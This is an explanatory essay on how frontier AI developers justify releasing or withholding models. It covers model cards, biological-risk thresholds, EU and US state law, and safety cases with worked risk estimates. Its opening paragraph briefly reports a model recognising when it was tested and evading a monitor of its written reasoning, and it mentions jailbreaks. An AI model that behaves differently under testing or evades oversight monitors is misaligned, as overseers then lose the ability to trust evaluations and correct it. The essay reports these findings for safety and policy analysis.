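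The GPT-6.2 card also contains reasons to trust test results less. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if tests are becoming more misleading and models more powerful, similar scores mean that safety is getting worse. That doesn't follow for every test, but a developer can't defend a release simply by pointing to an unchanged score. Mowshowitz also credits OpenAI for reporting a drop in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, and for openly placing GPT-6.2 Astra above its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

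### Claude Mythos 5.2 and biology

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers help with novel weapons. Anthropic had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which covers existing weapons. In a commentary that month, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

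An outsider could check what Anthropic had concluded and that it had restricted access to the model. It is harder to check how often the tests would miss a model that had crossed the threshold. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that Mythos 5.2 had crossed it, and that a model below the threshold always gets the verdict "not crossed". This verdict lowers the chance to about 2% if the tests miss 20% of the models that have crossed, but only to about 8% if they miss 80%. Nobody can measure the miss rate directly, because that would require models known to be capable of designing new weapons.

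Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological risk as they had for cyberattacks, but they also found too little data to support one, so they listed what was missing. In biology, a capability threshold backed by expert judgement may be the best a developer can do for now, but the developer should publish the experts' reasons and any disagreements among them.

A developer that withholds a model but keeps using it has to justify that decision too. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely, and some people had proposed reserving future models for internal use. A spokesperson for Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models have already caused serious incidents,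 including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face. Restricting a model to its developer also concentrates the benefits, which makes it harder to argue that other people should accept the remaining risk.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a justification. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, decide with a safety margin whether a model's risks are acceptable, and not proceed if they are not. Before putting a model on the European market, they must also send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why its risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats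 this duty almost word for word. But the developer still chooses the tiers and the level of acceptable risk, and the public may see only a summary of the report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes their thresholds and how they use them when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the law sets no limit on how much risk they may take. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

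The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that publishes a 1% risk threshold and releases a model with an estimated risk of 1.2% has plainly broken its framework, while one that promises a holistic judgement has hardly any way to do so. Defenders of numerical thresholds are right that a stated limit is easier to challenge, but this gives a company's lawyers a reason not to state one. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring a minimum level of detail in the frameworks.

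New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. The ban would have let a court judge whether a release was justified, not only whether the developer had disclosed its reasoning.

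*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), defends California's approach as a response to uncertainty. Governments that act too early may lock in ineffective rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Until the state can check more, the law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. *Trust but Verify* says that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It leaves open how detailed company frameworks should be.

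Independent reviewers are also scarce. By the time the report appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives incident reports. These moves suggest that few people are qualified for this work, though they don't discredit the report.

European data protection law gives individuals a stronger right to reasons when a score decides something about them. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's estimate of someone's ability to pay can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally makes the choice. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025) began when a phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles applied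 to their data. A complex formula is not enough, and a company that claims a trade secret must let a court or data protection authority weigh the competing interests. These rulings don't cover the release of a whole model, which isn't a decision about a person, but they could matter if an automated score led a developer to refuse someone access and the refusal significantly affected that person. By similar reasoning to SCHUFA, if a board always follows a risk estimate, whoever produces the estimate has in effect made the decision and should be able to explain it.

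### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer of a safety case starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to produce safety cases.

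For the 0.9% case, the overall claim might be that public release through the developer's servers carries less than a 1% risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack within a year. The developer could support this by claiming that there is a 10% chance that a capable group gets past the safeguards, and a 9% chance that such a group then carries out an attack of that size before the developer cuts off its access. Multiplying these gives 0.9%. Evidence for the first claim would come from attempts to break the safeguards, and evidence for the second from simulated attacks and records of how quickly staff have stopped misuse. The developer would also have to state its assumptions, such as that nobody steals the model's weights.

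A published safety case gives outsiders specific assumptions to challenge. Suppose a university team finds a new jailbreak and shows that the chance of getting past the safeguards is 20%. The estimated risk doubles from 0.9% to 1.8%, and the case for release fails until the developer fixes the problem. If the developer had published only "0.9%", the team wouldn't know whether the estimate already allowed for such a jailbreak. A safety case also makes it easier to see when to reconsider a release. For example, if someone steals the weights, an assumption has failed and the old estimate no longer applies.

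*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies set up processes for writing and reviewing safety cases. It also recommends that governments encourage companies to share them and consider using them to assess compliance with future rules. Developers have not yet got that far. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. In it, the company says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

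A safety case has weaknesses of its own. Its claims may each be probable but much less probable together. If it depends on ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The writer can also address only dangers that someone has thought of. And since the aim is to show that a system is "acceptably safe", the case needs a standard of acceptability from somewhere else. Even if it shows that the risk is below 1%, people can still dispute whether 1% is acceptable.

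Safety cases fail worst when the writer starts by assuming the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork, left many hazards unresolved and missed the danger that probably caused the fire. A developer that has already announced a launch date is under similar pressure to assume its system is safe.

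Independent reviewers can counter this if they have enough access and freedom to disagree. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which four outside organisations examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The pilot's protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Reviewers could go further and write the best case against a release before the company decides. If the company published that case alongside its own case for release, as far as security allows, regulators and the public could see which objections it had answered and which risks it had chosen to accept.
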